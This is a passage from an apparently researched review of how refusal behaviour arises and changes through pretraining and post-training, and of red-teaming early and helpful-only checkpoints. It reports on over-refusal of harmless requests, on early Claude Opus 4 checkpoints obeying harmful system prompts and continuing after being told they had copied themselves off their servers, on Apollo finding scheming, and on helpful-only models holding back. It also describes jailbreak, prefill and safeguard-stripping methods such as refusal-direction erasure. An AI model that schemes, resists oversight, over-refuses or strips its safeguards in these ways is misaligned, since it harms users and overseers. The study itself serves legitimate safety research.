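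Post-training with some refusal data then brought both kinds of model close to zero on standard harmful requests, which hid the difference between them. It reappeared when the researchers trained the models further on harmless mathematics problems, a step that is known to weaken refusals. They repeated this for several pretraining mixtures, each adding an ingredient to the one before, apart from the first:

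| Pretraining data | Harmful answers after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 for harm | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |

Adding the warning tags and the modified search lowered the rate to 8.4%. The second row fits poorly with the idea that base models refuse because of filtering, since the model trained only on the safest text did worst. However, these models had all already been through post-training, so we can infer little from the comparison about what their base versions would have done.

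Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tried to erase the refusal direction from the checkpoints that Maini's team had released for the separate mixtures. They sent 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts to every model before and after the edit. The checkpoint trained on rewritten text without refusals or tags declined the largest number of harmful prompts before the edit, but it lost many of those refusals afterward. Among the safety-pretrained checkpoints, the one trained with the full recipe lost the fewest refusals. The researchers conclude that a model is more robust when its safety training combines several kinds of signal.

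There are reasons to be careful with this result. The paper describes refusal training alone as fragile, but none of its checkpoints had only refusal dialogues, and the one that combined them with rewritten text held up fairly well. The edit is also odd. As the paper describes it, the researchers subtracted the average activation of each group of prompts before looking for the direction, which removes the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts that the refusal direction is supposed to capture. A checkpoint may therefore have survived because the edit missed its target. That would also fit the result for Qwen3, an ordinary open model that lost nothing.

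*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond example refusals. It cuts pretraining documents into segments of up to about 100 words and uses a small classifier to add a verdict, safe or unsafe, after each one. An end-of-text marker follows each unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop there. The verdicts continue in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The resulting 1.7-billion-parameter model had an attack success rate near zero on direct harmful requests, as did SafeLM and a standard model, but it was the most robust of the three against prefilled answers and optimized suffixes. It also resisted these attacks better than a version that had seen verdicts only in post-training, and it recognized 91% of unsafe responses, compared with that version's 80%.

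Li and colleagues' other experiment shows why clean data may not be enough. They trained small models on an invented world of drugs and their effects. A user could ask what a drug does, but asking for a drug that causes a condition such as heart failure counted as harmful. They removed every text that ran in the harmful direction, from effect to drug. With a prefilled answer, the model still gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time, because it had inferred the reverse from the permitted text. Adding verdicts cut this to 7.6%. A base model can thus be dangerous without having read anything forbidden, in which case it needs some tendency to decline.

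Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to give the model a character by inserting short first-person reflections into about 10% of pretraining documents. In each reflection, a speaker introduced by a special assistant marker comments on the text in light of a written list of values. Post-training then connects this speaker to the assistant that users talk to. In 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens, the reflections lowered attack success rates after SFT, whether they were inserted throughout pretraining or only near the end.

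Minder and colleagues also checked for over-refusal. At 1.7 billion parameters, their variants refused 13.6% to 17.2% of harmless requests. SafeLM had a lower attack success rate but refused 33.2%. When they applied their own SFT to SafeLM's base model, its over-refusal fell to 17.3% and its attack success rate rose. Some of SafeLM's apparent robustness therefore came from its post-training, and some of that was over-refusal.

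Both teams ran their jailbreaks on models that had been through SFT. The results support the idea that pretraining can contribute to a safeguard, but they don't show how the base models would have fared under the same attacks.

### How much of the result comes from the prompt

A skeptic can accept these findings and still argue that a test on a base model measures the prompt as much as the model. A few sentences of description raised Pythia from 13% to 100%. Gemma 2's base model mostly repeated the request or produced nonsense when given the official chat template, and the researchers had to alter the template slightly to get refusals worth counting.

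Wang, Dravid and colleagues gave Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter base model 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that resemble them, and wrote the first few tokens of each answer themselves. When the answer began with an apology, the model refused requests of both kinds, including a harmless one about stopping a Python program. When it began with a casual word of agreement, set off on a new line, the model first considered the request and then refused selectively, much as the finished Olmo models do. With this opening, 0.2% of its responses to the unsafe requests were harmful. Changing only the punctuation and spacing around the word raised that to 42.4%.

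This amounts to a prefilled-answer attack on a base model, and a successful one. It also shows how a template can change the outcome when nobody is attacking. Write $x$ for the request together with its template and $c$ for the opening of the answer. Then

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(\text{harmful} \mid x, c)$$

Suppose the model used only the two openings with rates of 0.2% and 42.4%. For the same model and request, a template that raised the chance of the worse opening from 10% to 50% would raise the overall rate from 4.4% to 21.3%.

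The same complaint applies to finished models, though. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that the Llama 2 and Gemma base models look much safer when researchers start their answers with a refusal. The gap between them and their finished versions shrinks considerably, because pretraining already teaches models to continue a refusal. The paper also found that post-training changes a model's predictions most in the first few tokens of the answer. Much of what post-training adds may therefore be a stronger habit of starting with a refusal.

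Minder and colleagues found a similar weakness in their finished models. Replacing the special assistant marker with the ordinary word "assistant" at test time erased the jailbreak robustness of every model, and those with the persona lost the most. Their scores on following the written values barely changed. If sensitivity to the template ruled out base models as targets, it would rule out these finished models too.

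A finished assistant differs from a base model in that its developer has chosen a template, which people who use it through the developer's website usually can't change. The refusal rate under that template describes the product they get. A base model has no default template, so a single refusal rate describes its behavior under one arbitrarily chosen template. Researchers who attack a base model should therefore repeat the test under several templates, keep the template the same with and without the attack, and include harmless requests each time. An attack that overturns refusals under most templates has found a weakness in the model, but if it works under only one, the template is the likelier explanation.

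## The case for testing unfinished models as an early warning

Developers attack their own models well before release to learn what a model could help someone do if its safeguards failed, which kinds of harm need more training data, and which faults to fix while they still can. They can learn all of this from a model that doesn't refuse reliably. Developers rarely defend the practice at length, but they describe it in technical papers and in system cards, the reports on testing that many of them publish with a new model.

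Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, come closest to a general defense. They recommend early access when the aim is to learn what a model can do before anyone adds safeguards, or to look for risks that nobody expected. They also warn that the results may be obsolete once the developer updates the model. In simplified form, this is how they compare the versions that testers might attack:

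| Version attacked | What testers can learn | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards yet | Which abilities are emerging, and what early post-training should address | Hard to use without post-training, so ability may look too low; differs from the release |
| Some safeguards, such as trained refusals | Whether those safeguards work, and what post-training has added to the model's abilities | Differs from the release |
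| Safeguards in the model and around it | Whether the surrounding safeguards work too | May lack the monitoring and enforcement of the released product |
| Released product | How the whole system holds up | Users already have access |

A model without post-training is a poor guide to ability as well as safety, because testers struggle to get good answers out of it.

### GPT-4 before and after its safety training

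OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack GPT-4 in August 2022, and more than 50 took part. The system card in *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers GPT-4-early, which OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions but gave minimal safety measures, and GPT-4-launch, which it trained further to be more helpful and less harmful. The experts worked with early versions, including GPT-4-early, and with predecessors of GPT-4-launch. OpenAI tested GPT-4-launch internally in March 2023.

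OpenAI left the base model out of the comparison because the experts found it hard to use. Even when looking for the risks of an unprotected model, OpenAI wanted one that followed instructions.

When OpenAI discussed GPT-4's risks, it often described the early version. In the published examples, GPT-4-early answered requests about mass killing and money laundering that GPT-4-launch declined. OpenAI picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how often either version answered such requests. The attacks helped OpenAI decide what to train. It added prompts from the red teamers to its safety data and collected rankings from people who were trying to get around the intended behavior. OpenAI said this made the model more robust but did not solve jailbreaks.

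The early version's answers are weak evidence of how often the launch version would comply, but better evidence of what it could do when it complied. OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams to the base model and to the model after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The averages were 73.7% and 74.0%, so post-training had hardly changed what the model knew. Scores on individual exams changed more, with microeconomics falling from 90.0% to 76.7% and one mathematics contest rising from 20% to 32%. OpenAI thought written answers would be difficult to compare fairly because the base model was worse at following instructions.

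GPT-4-early wasn't quite a helpful-only model, since OpenAI found that it sometimes refused harmless requests. Safety training had to correct refusals in both directions.

### Llama 2, round by round

Meta published numbers for the same kind of work. As *Llama 2* (2023) describes, more than 350 people attacked the chat model during development, in rounds spread over several months. After each exercise, Meta used the results to train later versions. It measured progress with the rate

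$$\gamma = \frac{\text{prompts that drew a violating response}}{\text{hours that testers spent}}$$

Meta called this the model's "robustness", although a lower value is better. For the 7-billion-parameter model, $\gamma$ fell from 1.8 to 0.45, so the time a tester needed to find a prompt that worked rose from about 33 minutes to about two and a quarter hours.

Meta also tried the prompts that had worked in one round on the next candidate, which rejected 90% of them on average. But Meta had been training on data from those same exercises, so the new candidate may simply have learned to refuse the attacks it had been shown. The hourly rate is a better sign of progress because testers could write new attacks each time, but it depends on the testers' skill and persistence. If Meta changed the mix of testers between rounds, that could explain part of the fall.

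The testers' notes also describe how the unsafe answers changed between versions. Early versions gave them without comment. Slightly later versions called the content inappropriate and then provided it anyway, and Meta reports that the latest ones no longer did so. Training had evidently taught the middle versions the wording of a refusal but not to withhold the content, so a judge that looks for stock phrases might have passed their answers as safe. The testers also found that asking early versions for a song or a story usually overcame their resistance to unsafe requests, and Meta learned from this what sort of examples the safety data lacked.

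Meta based its claims about the released model on a separate test of the finished chat models, not on these early rounds. In that test, people rated the models' responses to about 2,000 adversarial prompts. Meta also tested later models during development, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes recurring red teaming as a guide to both development and safeguards.

### A missing dataset in Claude Opus 4

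Perhaps the best argument for attacking models early comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4. Early checkpoints were far too ready to obey harmful system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation. In a simulated environment, one checkpoint searched for weapons-grade nuclear material when its system prompt cast it as a shopping assistant for illegal markets. In another test, early checkpoints complied almost every time with a system prompt to help sell sham medical products through an advice app.

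While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts. It restored the data and made several other changes, because it didn't think the omission was the only cause. In the test with sham medical products, the final model returned to the much lower rate of earlier Claude models.

The early attack was useful because the model's safeguard was incomplete in a way that nobody had intended. A test of the finished model would presumably have exposed the same fault, but with less time to repair it.

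Anthropic found that one early checkpoint sometimes hallucinated details from the fictional scenarios in a research paper about deceptive AI, especially when testers started its reasoning with a formatting tag from that paper. The fault was in the pretraining data, which contained about 150,000 transcripts from the paper without the instructions that explained the fiction. Anthropic trained the model on corrected responses to the same prompts, which removed most of the behavior.

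### Helpful-only models as a measure of ability

Developers use helpful-only models to measure ability separately from refusal. Such a model also stands in for what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the finished model, or by stealing its weights and training away the refusals.

For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested several helpful-only checkpoints, several with broad safety training, and the final release candidates. Some did better on biology and others on hacking, so Anthropic included every checkpoint's scores in the report for its decision-makers. Using the highest score slightly overstates ability, but overestimating danger is better than underestimating it. Suppose five checkpoints can each solve 40% of such tasks, and each is tested on a different set of 50. The best score among the five would average about 48% by chance.

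Results from helpful-only and fully trained models make most sense together. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run an influence operation by itself, and that the fully trained version refused such tasks. A jailbreak that removed the refusals would therefore still leave a model that lacked the ability to run such an operation by itself.

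Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, make a general version of this argument in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025). A model with dangerous abilities and strong refusals might be acceptable on a company's website but not as a download, while one with weak refusals and no dangerous abilities might be safe to release, though its developer would need better safeguards before building a stronger model.

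They had no helpful-only versions of the leading models to test, so they estimated ability from multiple-choice chemistry questions that finished models rarely refuse, and measured compliance on 39 open-ended dangerous questions. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o looked equally capable, with both answering 70% to 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. But their safeguards were very different, as GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous questions and o1 with only 10% to 15%.

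A helpful-only model is more dangerous to keep on a company's servers than the finished assistant, and Bowen and colleagues accept that developers would have to restrict access to it.

### Putting a number on the safeguard

The same four researchers also built software that makes this comparison for models with downloadable weights. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, start from a finished assistant and remove its safeguards, so they approach the unprotected model from the opposite end of training. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as

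$$E = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

and the safety gap as $E_{\text{stripped}} - E_{\text{original}}$. Accuracy comes from multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biology that are related to weapons but harmless in themselves. The software reads off which of the four options the model considers most probable, so it gets an answer even if the model would have refused. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model goes along with, as scored by StrongREJECT's judge.

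The toolkit strips safeguards either by fine-tuning the model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or by erasing the refusal direction from the weights. In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on biology rose from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Compliance with dangerous biology requests rose from fewer than 5% of requests for most of the original models to up to 95% for the stripped ones.

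Values near those extremes show how the formula behaves:

| Illustrative model | Accuracy | $E$ at 5% compliance | $E$ at 95% compliance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Small | 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The gap widens with size, even though the refusals are equally strong in every row, because the larger model has more knowledge for the refusals to block. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in both model families they tested. A large gap therefore doesn't indicate a bad safeguard, since a safeguard that blocked nothing would produce no gap.

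The last row shows a weakness in the measure. A model that knows nothing about biology can still get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, so it would seem to have some dangerous capability as soon as it stopped refusing. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than the individual scores. The toolkit is also designed for a chat format and may need adapting for base models, according to FAR.AI's post *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*.

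### Helpful-only models that hold back

The main objection is that a helpful-only model may still refuse, or may give a less complete answer than it could. Anthropic reviewed the written reasoning of the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 from its tests. On a task asking for detailed instructions for synthesizing influenza, the model planned to give a less detailed answer for safety reasons in about 2% of the transcripts. Bowen and colleagues point to a worse case at Meta, where models tested "without guardrails" on cybersecurity kept refusing.

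If a model can do a share $a$ of the tasks but holds back on a share $r$, its score will be about

$$s = a(1 - r)$$

assuming that it holds back equally often on the tasks it can do and those it can't. A score of 40% with $r$ at 2% implies a true ability of about 41%, which hardly matters. With $r$ at 30%, the true ability would be 57%. Developers should therefore report how often their helpful-only models refuse. Bowen and colleagues complain that Anthropic's earlier cards, for Claude 3 and 3.5, described a "low-refusal" version without giving its refusal rate.

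Removing refusals can also damage a model. Dombrowski and colleagues put 100 harmless trivia questions to Llama models whose refusals they had removed. Fine-tuning had typically lowered the quality of the answers by 10 to 30 percentage points, while erasing the refusal direction had done little damage. The damage from fine-tuning did not show up in the multiple-choice scores.

For these reasons, Bowen and colleagues treat ability scores as lower bounds. A high score is good evidence that the model has a dangerous ability, but a low one is weaker evidence that it doesn't. This is awkward for developers, who mostly want the tests for reassurance. The safety gap is less clearly a lower bound, because it combines accuracy on harmless questions with compliance on dangerous ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the gap would be too high for a model that knows the textbook facts but answers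 dangerous questions badly.

High scores can also mislead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the helpful-only version reached a range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic considered the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for its scores to distinguish between strong models, and the model had manipulated only simulated people.

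### Which version the rules cover

Lawmakers have been slower than developers to distinguish between versions of a model. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have required reasonable care against critical harms but did not explicitly call for tests with and without safeguards. The second draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asked developers to compare a model's assessed risk with and without safety measures, and to evaluate what the model can do separately from what it tends to do. Bowen and colleagues welcomed this in March 2025 but warned that later drafts might drop it.

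By September 2026, Anthropic had a single framework for complying with the EU Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Under it, outside evaluators test different versions of a model, "for example with harmlessness training, without it, or both". This is Anthropic's description of how it complies, not the wording of either rule, and it doesn't specify which version a given evaluator gets. It is still a change from early 2025, when Bowen and colleagues found that government institutes and other outside evaluators mostly tested finished models.

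Any rule would need careful definitions. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, and Anthropic describes Mythos as the version with "no safeguards" when explaining which one it tests. Yet Mythos refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. "No safeguards" evidently refers to the filters around the model, not its refusal training. A law that required a test "without safeguards" could lead one developer to test a model like Mythos and another to test a helpful-only version.

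### What an early attack can support

An attack on an unfinished model can show that the tested checkpoint has a fault. It can also show that the model has an ability, which later training probably won't remove unless the developer sets out to remove it. Neither finding depends on whether the model has learned to refuse. Early attacks are a less certain guide to how the finished safeguard will perform, since faults in Claude Opus 4 turned out in opposite ways.

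The early checkpoints' obedience to harmful system prompts had mostly disappeared by release, but a related fault remained. In one set of tests, the prompt told the model that it had already copied itself off Anthropic's servers without permission and should carry on operating, and the model generally did. Anthropic found that its ordinary training hardly penalized this and added countermeasures very late, but reported that the behavior was still largely present in the final model. Testers who saw only the early results could not have known which fault would last, because that depended on what Anthropic did next.

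Early warnings are hard to judge as predictions. If a developer acts on one and the fault goes away, the warning has worked, but it looks like a false alarm to anyone who compares the early result with the released model. A clean early result is also an unreliable forecast, because later training can weaken a safeguard as well as strengthen it.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, examined an early checkpoint of the same model and found so much scheming that it advised against deploying that version, even inside the company. Anthropic attributed most of this to the fault with system prompts, which it had not yet fixed. Based on similar scenarios in its own automated tests, it believed that the final model behaved roughly like other released models, but it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final version. Anthropic may well have been right, but the public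 had a detailed warning about the early checkpoint and only indirect evidence about the model it could use.

The remedy is to rerun the same attacks on the release candidate. Developers sometimes do this kind of checking even when little has changed. Claude Opus 4.1 was only an incremental improvement on Opus 4, but Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* describes new targeted safety tests to verify that the risks had stayed the same.

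## How refusal rates change from one training stage to the next

In the open recipes where researchers have tested every stage, models learn to refuse mostly during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning can then weaken or strengthen refusal, depending on what they reward. Most of the evidence comes from checkpoints that developers trained for other purposes, so it shows when refusal changed more clearly than why.

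### Olmo 3 at every stage

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, three stages each of the Instruct and Think models (Think writes out its reasoning before answering), and five models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base. They used 1,200 requests from AILuminate, an MLCommons safety benchmark, and 436 of the 440 in SORRY-Bench (a loading error lost the other four). Each checkpoint answered each request once, always choosing its most probable next token. A Claude model labelled the final answer unsafe if it gave real help with the harmful request and safe otherwise. The researchers applied no attack, so the results are unsafe rates for unmodified requests. For SORRY-Bench, they also ran the benchmark's own judge, which counts answers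 as harmful much more often.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench, its own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |

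Instruct's SFT starts from Think's SFT checkpoint, so the Instruct model has gone through two rounds of SFT. Its rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 39.0% to 8.9% after the first round and to 3.0% after the second, then rose to 5.3% and ended at 3.9%. The first round accounts for 30 points of the 36-point drop.

The judge counts harmless rambling as safe, as well as refusals, so the base model's 39.0% does not mean it refused the other 61%. The base model received requests in a plain completion format, while later checkpoints had their own chat templates, so some of the first drop could come from the change of format.

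The rise in unsafe answers at DPO is small on SORRY-Bench. The Instruct model gave about ten more unsafe answers out of 436, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the change runs from just below zero to about five percentage points. The evidence from AILuminate is firmer, with a rise of about four points and an interval of roughly two to six. The rate also rose clearly when scored by SORRY-Bench's own judge, from 14.2% to 24.9%. The effect of reinforcement learning on the Instruct model is less certain, because the rate fell very slightly on one benchmark and rose very slightly on the other.

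Olmo's developers saw a different pattern in their own tests, which used a safety score where higher is better. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 89.5 after SFT, 89.9 after DPO and 87.6 at the end of training. The Think model rose at every stage, from 65.8 to 67.7 and then 70.7, but the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model fell from 92.1 to 88.9 at DPO. Changes of a few points after SFT evidently depend on the requests and the judge, so they shouldn't be taken as a general effect of DPO. The drop at SFT is far too large for those differences to explain.

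These figures don't measure how many harmless requests the checkpoints refused. If the Instruct model over-refused after SFT, some of the later rise in unsafe answers could be a side effect of correcting that. Latif and colleagues also took only one answer per request. They did repeat the test on the Instruct SFT checkpoint with more randomness in the sampling, and its unsafe rate stayed broadly stable at ordinary settings.

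The finished Think model gave more unsafe answers than the finished Instruct model, by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. The two models also had different training data, so this gap doesn't show that learning to reason weakens refusal. Ettinger and colleagues used DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to write Think's answers to safety prompts. Instruct's SFT included further safety prompts, and its DPO used more than twice as many as Think's 11,881.

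Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison because users can switch its reasoning on and off without changing the weights. Latif and colleagues found that switching it on raised the unsafe rate at all four sizes they tested, by between 1.7 and 9.1 points, though the smallest increase could be chance. Part of the gap between the Olmo models may therefore come from reasoning while answering and part from training, but the study's data can't show how much each contributes.

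### Reinforcement learning without refusal training

The five remaining checkpoints, which Olmo's developers call RL-Zero, skipped SFT and DPO. The developers trained each on a different kind of task, none of them safety-related. These checkpoints come close to a test of whether a model that learns to follow instructions also starts to refuse.

| Trained directly from base on | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench, its own judge |
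|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | 10.3% | 13.9% | 18.1% |
| A mix of all four tasks | 20.2% | 25.8% | 37.2% |
| Code | 25.7% | 32.8% | 47.3% |
| Mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% | 44.1% |
| General chat | 55.7% | 59.3% | 89.0% |

The model trained on precise instructions was nearly as safe on this measure as Think after SFT, even though its training data at this stage contained no refusals. One explanation is that the base model already tended to refuse, perhaps because of its midtraining data, and that training it to treat the input as a request made it do so more often.

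The reward suggests a more mundane explanation. In Olmo's reinforcement learning, a program gives full marks to any answer that satisfies the constraints in the request, whether or not the answer is useful. A model can therefore learn to produce text that meets the constraints but has little content, and the judge would label such text safe. Latif and colleagues don't report how many of the answers were explicit refusals, or how the model handled harmless requests, so either explanation could be right.

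For general chat, the reward is instead another language model's score for the quality of each answer, which presumably favors full and willing answers. The resulting checkpoint is close to a helpful-only model. It was more harmful than the base model on both benchmarks and fulfilled 89.0% of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests, as scored by that benchmark's own judge.

Learning to follow instructions thus has no fixed effect on the unsafe rate. Two models trained from the same base, neither given refusal training after the base stage, ended 45 points apart on SORRY-Bench. The mathematics model used its own template but stayed within four points of the base rate on both benchmarks, which makes it less likely that the change of format explains most of the drop at SFT.

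### Inside supervised fine-tuning

A comparison between the start and end of SFT hides what happens in between. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, followed refusal through this stage in the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained it on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals that GPT-4o had written. At intervals they measured how likely the model was to refuse, even if it didn't actually do so, with the sum

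$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x) = \sum_{y \in S} P(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the request and $S$ is a fixed list of refusal phrases.

They tracked three example requests: one that was harmful, one that only sounded harmful (how to cut jobs at a company), and one that asked what happens when a hurricane forms. In the early and middle parts of training, the refusal probability for the hurricane question reached about 10%. In a larger test, the refusal probability also rose sharply for harmful requests, harmless requests that sounded harmful, and ordinary instructions.

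The 10% is a sum over a list of phrases, some of which are the beginnings of longer ones, so it can count the same refusal twice. This means it is not quite a probability, and it shows the direction of change better than how often a user would meet a refusal. But the model's actual answers also changed. As it learned to refuse more of the harmful requests, it refused more of the harmless ones that sounded like them, and by the end it refused more than 20% of these.

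Lu and colleagues explain the spread by looking at how one training example affects the model's answers to other requests. If the model trains on request $x$ with answer $y$, the change in its probability of giving the same answer to another request $x'$ is roughly

$$\Delta P(y \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

$K$ measures how similarly training on each of the two requests changes the model's weights. If it is large, what the model learns from one request carries over to the other. The researchers estimated $K$ for small groups of requests and found that it was high between harmful requests and harmless ones that sounded harmful, and that it stayed high throughout SFT. SFT taught the model to refuse but did little to teach it which requests to refuse.

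To narrow the refusals, the researchers added a stage before SFT. It pushed the model's internal activations for 500 harmful requests away from its activations for 250 harmless requests that sounded harmful. After the same SFT, the model answered 83% of the harmless requests in a collection called OR-Bench, up from 72%, and its safety score on harmful requests rose from 72% to 81%. The larger Qwen2.5-7B improved more on OR-Bench, from 34% to 71%, with almost no loss of safety. Adding the 250 harmless requests to the SFT data instead helped less, and made the smaller model slightly worse on OR-Bench.

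A checkpoint from the middle of SFT may refuse many harmful requests largely because of a general tendency to refuse, which also affects its responses to harmless ones. An attack that weakens this tendency would look like a successful jailbreak, but the result might not predict much about a later model that has learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

SFT teaches a model to refuse harmful requests only if the training data teaches refusal. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) report results for models fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 51.4% of plain harmful requests, and its reasoning nearly always began with how to do what the user asked. A 1.5-billion-parameter version had an average attack success rate of 28.9%, compared with 6.7% and 1.6% for two models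 of the same size whose training included reasoning about safety.

Ordinary examples can also weaken the effect of refusal examples in the same dataset. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) traces losses of safety to particular training examples and removes them. Training on the filtered data lowered attack success in all four models tested and left capability about the same. Over-refusal did not rise in the small Llama model (67.1% with filtering, 70.9% without). How often a model refuses after SFT therefore depends on the rest of the data as well as on the number of refusal examples.

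### When preference training wears refusal away

Wang, He and colleagues tested 59 small open models with eleven kinds of attack and a plain request, each using 70 harmful questions. They left out base models because these understand requests poorly. Some developers had published a model both after SFT alone and after a further round of DPO. In most comparisons, attack success rates were 10 to 40 points lower for the SFT-only version.

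The table below shows three pairs for comparison. Its second column is the average over the eleven attacks, calculated from the published results and excluding the plain request.

| Model | Plain unsafe rate | Average under attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-2B, SFT | 18.6% | 43.8% | +25.2 points |
| MiniCPM-2B, SFT and DPO | 45.7% | 61.9% | +16.2 points |
| H2O-Danube-1.8B, SFT | 61.4% | 52.5% | −8.9 points |
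| H2O-Danube-1.8B, SFT and DPO | 60.0% | 63.0% | +3.0 points |
| H2O-Danube2-1.8B, SFT | 41.4% | 57.0% | +15.6 points |
| H2O-Danube2-1.8B, SFT and DPO | 51.4% | 63.7% | +12.3 points |

MiniCPM had the clearest drop in refusals. After DPO, it answered more than twice as many harmful questions without an attack as before. Attacks then increased that number by less than they had before DPO, so a reader who looked only at the last column would think DPO had made the model more resistant to attacks.

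The first Danube model behaved differently. DPO barely changed its answers to plain requests, most of which it already answered, but attacks started to help. The success rate of one attack, which combines a long template with an optimized suffix, rose from 38.6% to 70.0%. Wang, He and colleagues think that small models often withstand elaborate attacks because they can't follow them, so DPO may simply have made this model better at following the attacker's instructions. The model became less safe in practice, but it hardly lost any of its tendency to refuse.

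The researchers also noticed that models with the extra DPO stage often began by refusing and then complied, which they call "compliance drift". They think this happens because preference data chosen for general helpfulness has few examples of proper refusals, so training favors willing answers and makes refusal wording less likely.

The mathematics of DPO makes this plausible. In the same symbols as DPO's objective, where $g$ is the rise in an answer's log-probability so far, each pair changes the weights in the direction

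$$w\,\big[\nabla \log p(y_c) - \nabla \log p(y_r)\big], \qquad w = \beta\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_r) - g(y_c)]\big)$$

The first term in the bracket makes the preferred answer $y_c$ more likely, and the second makes the rejected answer $y_r$ less likely. The formula does not distinguish a bad answer from a refusal. If the rejected answer to a harmless question opens with an apology, training makes that opening less likely. Lu and colleagues' reasoning implies that the effect should carry over to similar requests, including harmful ones that warrant a refusal.

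Even data collected for safety can contain such pairs. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used a language model to check two widely used preference datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, because people had often rejected them for being unhelpful. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because "preferred" meant only the less harmful of two answers. A developer who used either dataset without checking it could unknowingly train a model toward harmful answers.

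Nobody has shown that this is what happened to MiniCPM. Wang, He and colleagues describe their analysis as largely observational, because developers don't disclose everything that differs between two releases. A shortage of safety prompts is a less convincing explanation for Olmo 3 Instruct, because its DPO data included plenty of them. However, the preference pairs in that data did not reliably pair a refusal with a harmful answer.

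### DPO aimed at safety

The same method, DPO, lowers attack success when the pairs contrast a safe answer with a harmful one. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) gave four finished Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 assistants an extra round of DPO. They first attacked each model and used its harmful answers as the rejected ones, so training made the model less likely to give such answers. Two unrelated models supplied the preferred answers, which were safe responses to the same requests.

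Training on about 2,000 such pairs cut the attack success rate by 10% to 30% and cost roughly $3 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers tested on topics and styles of attack that they had kept out of training, so the models hadn't just memorized the attacks. The judge, Llama Guard 3, agreed with human labels about 78% of the time, while the people agreed with one another about 75% of the time.

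These assistants already refused before the extra training, but Kumar and colleagues started from three models whose refusals had been removed, to test how well DPO could restore them. They used only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. They compared ordinary DPO, which takes the pairs in random order, with a version that takes them from easy to hard.

A pair counts as easy if the untrained model's own answer already resembles the safe one. Training runs in three stages of increasing difficulty, each of which gradually adds harder pairs. At the start of a new stage, the current model becomes the reference from which DPO measures change, resetting $g$ to zero. Compared with ordinary DPO, this staged training lowered the average success rate of five attacks by 16.5 percentage points and the rate of harmful answers on unfamiliar requests by 13.6 points, with over-refusal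 close to zero. The order of training can therefore matter as well as the data. One weakness is that GPT-4o-mini both selected the training pairs and judged the results, so any blind spot it has would affect both.

### Reinforcement learning after DPO

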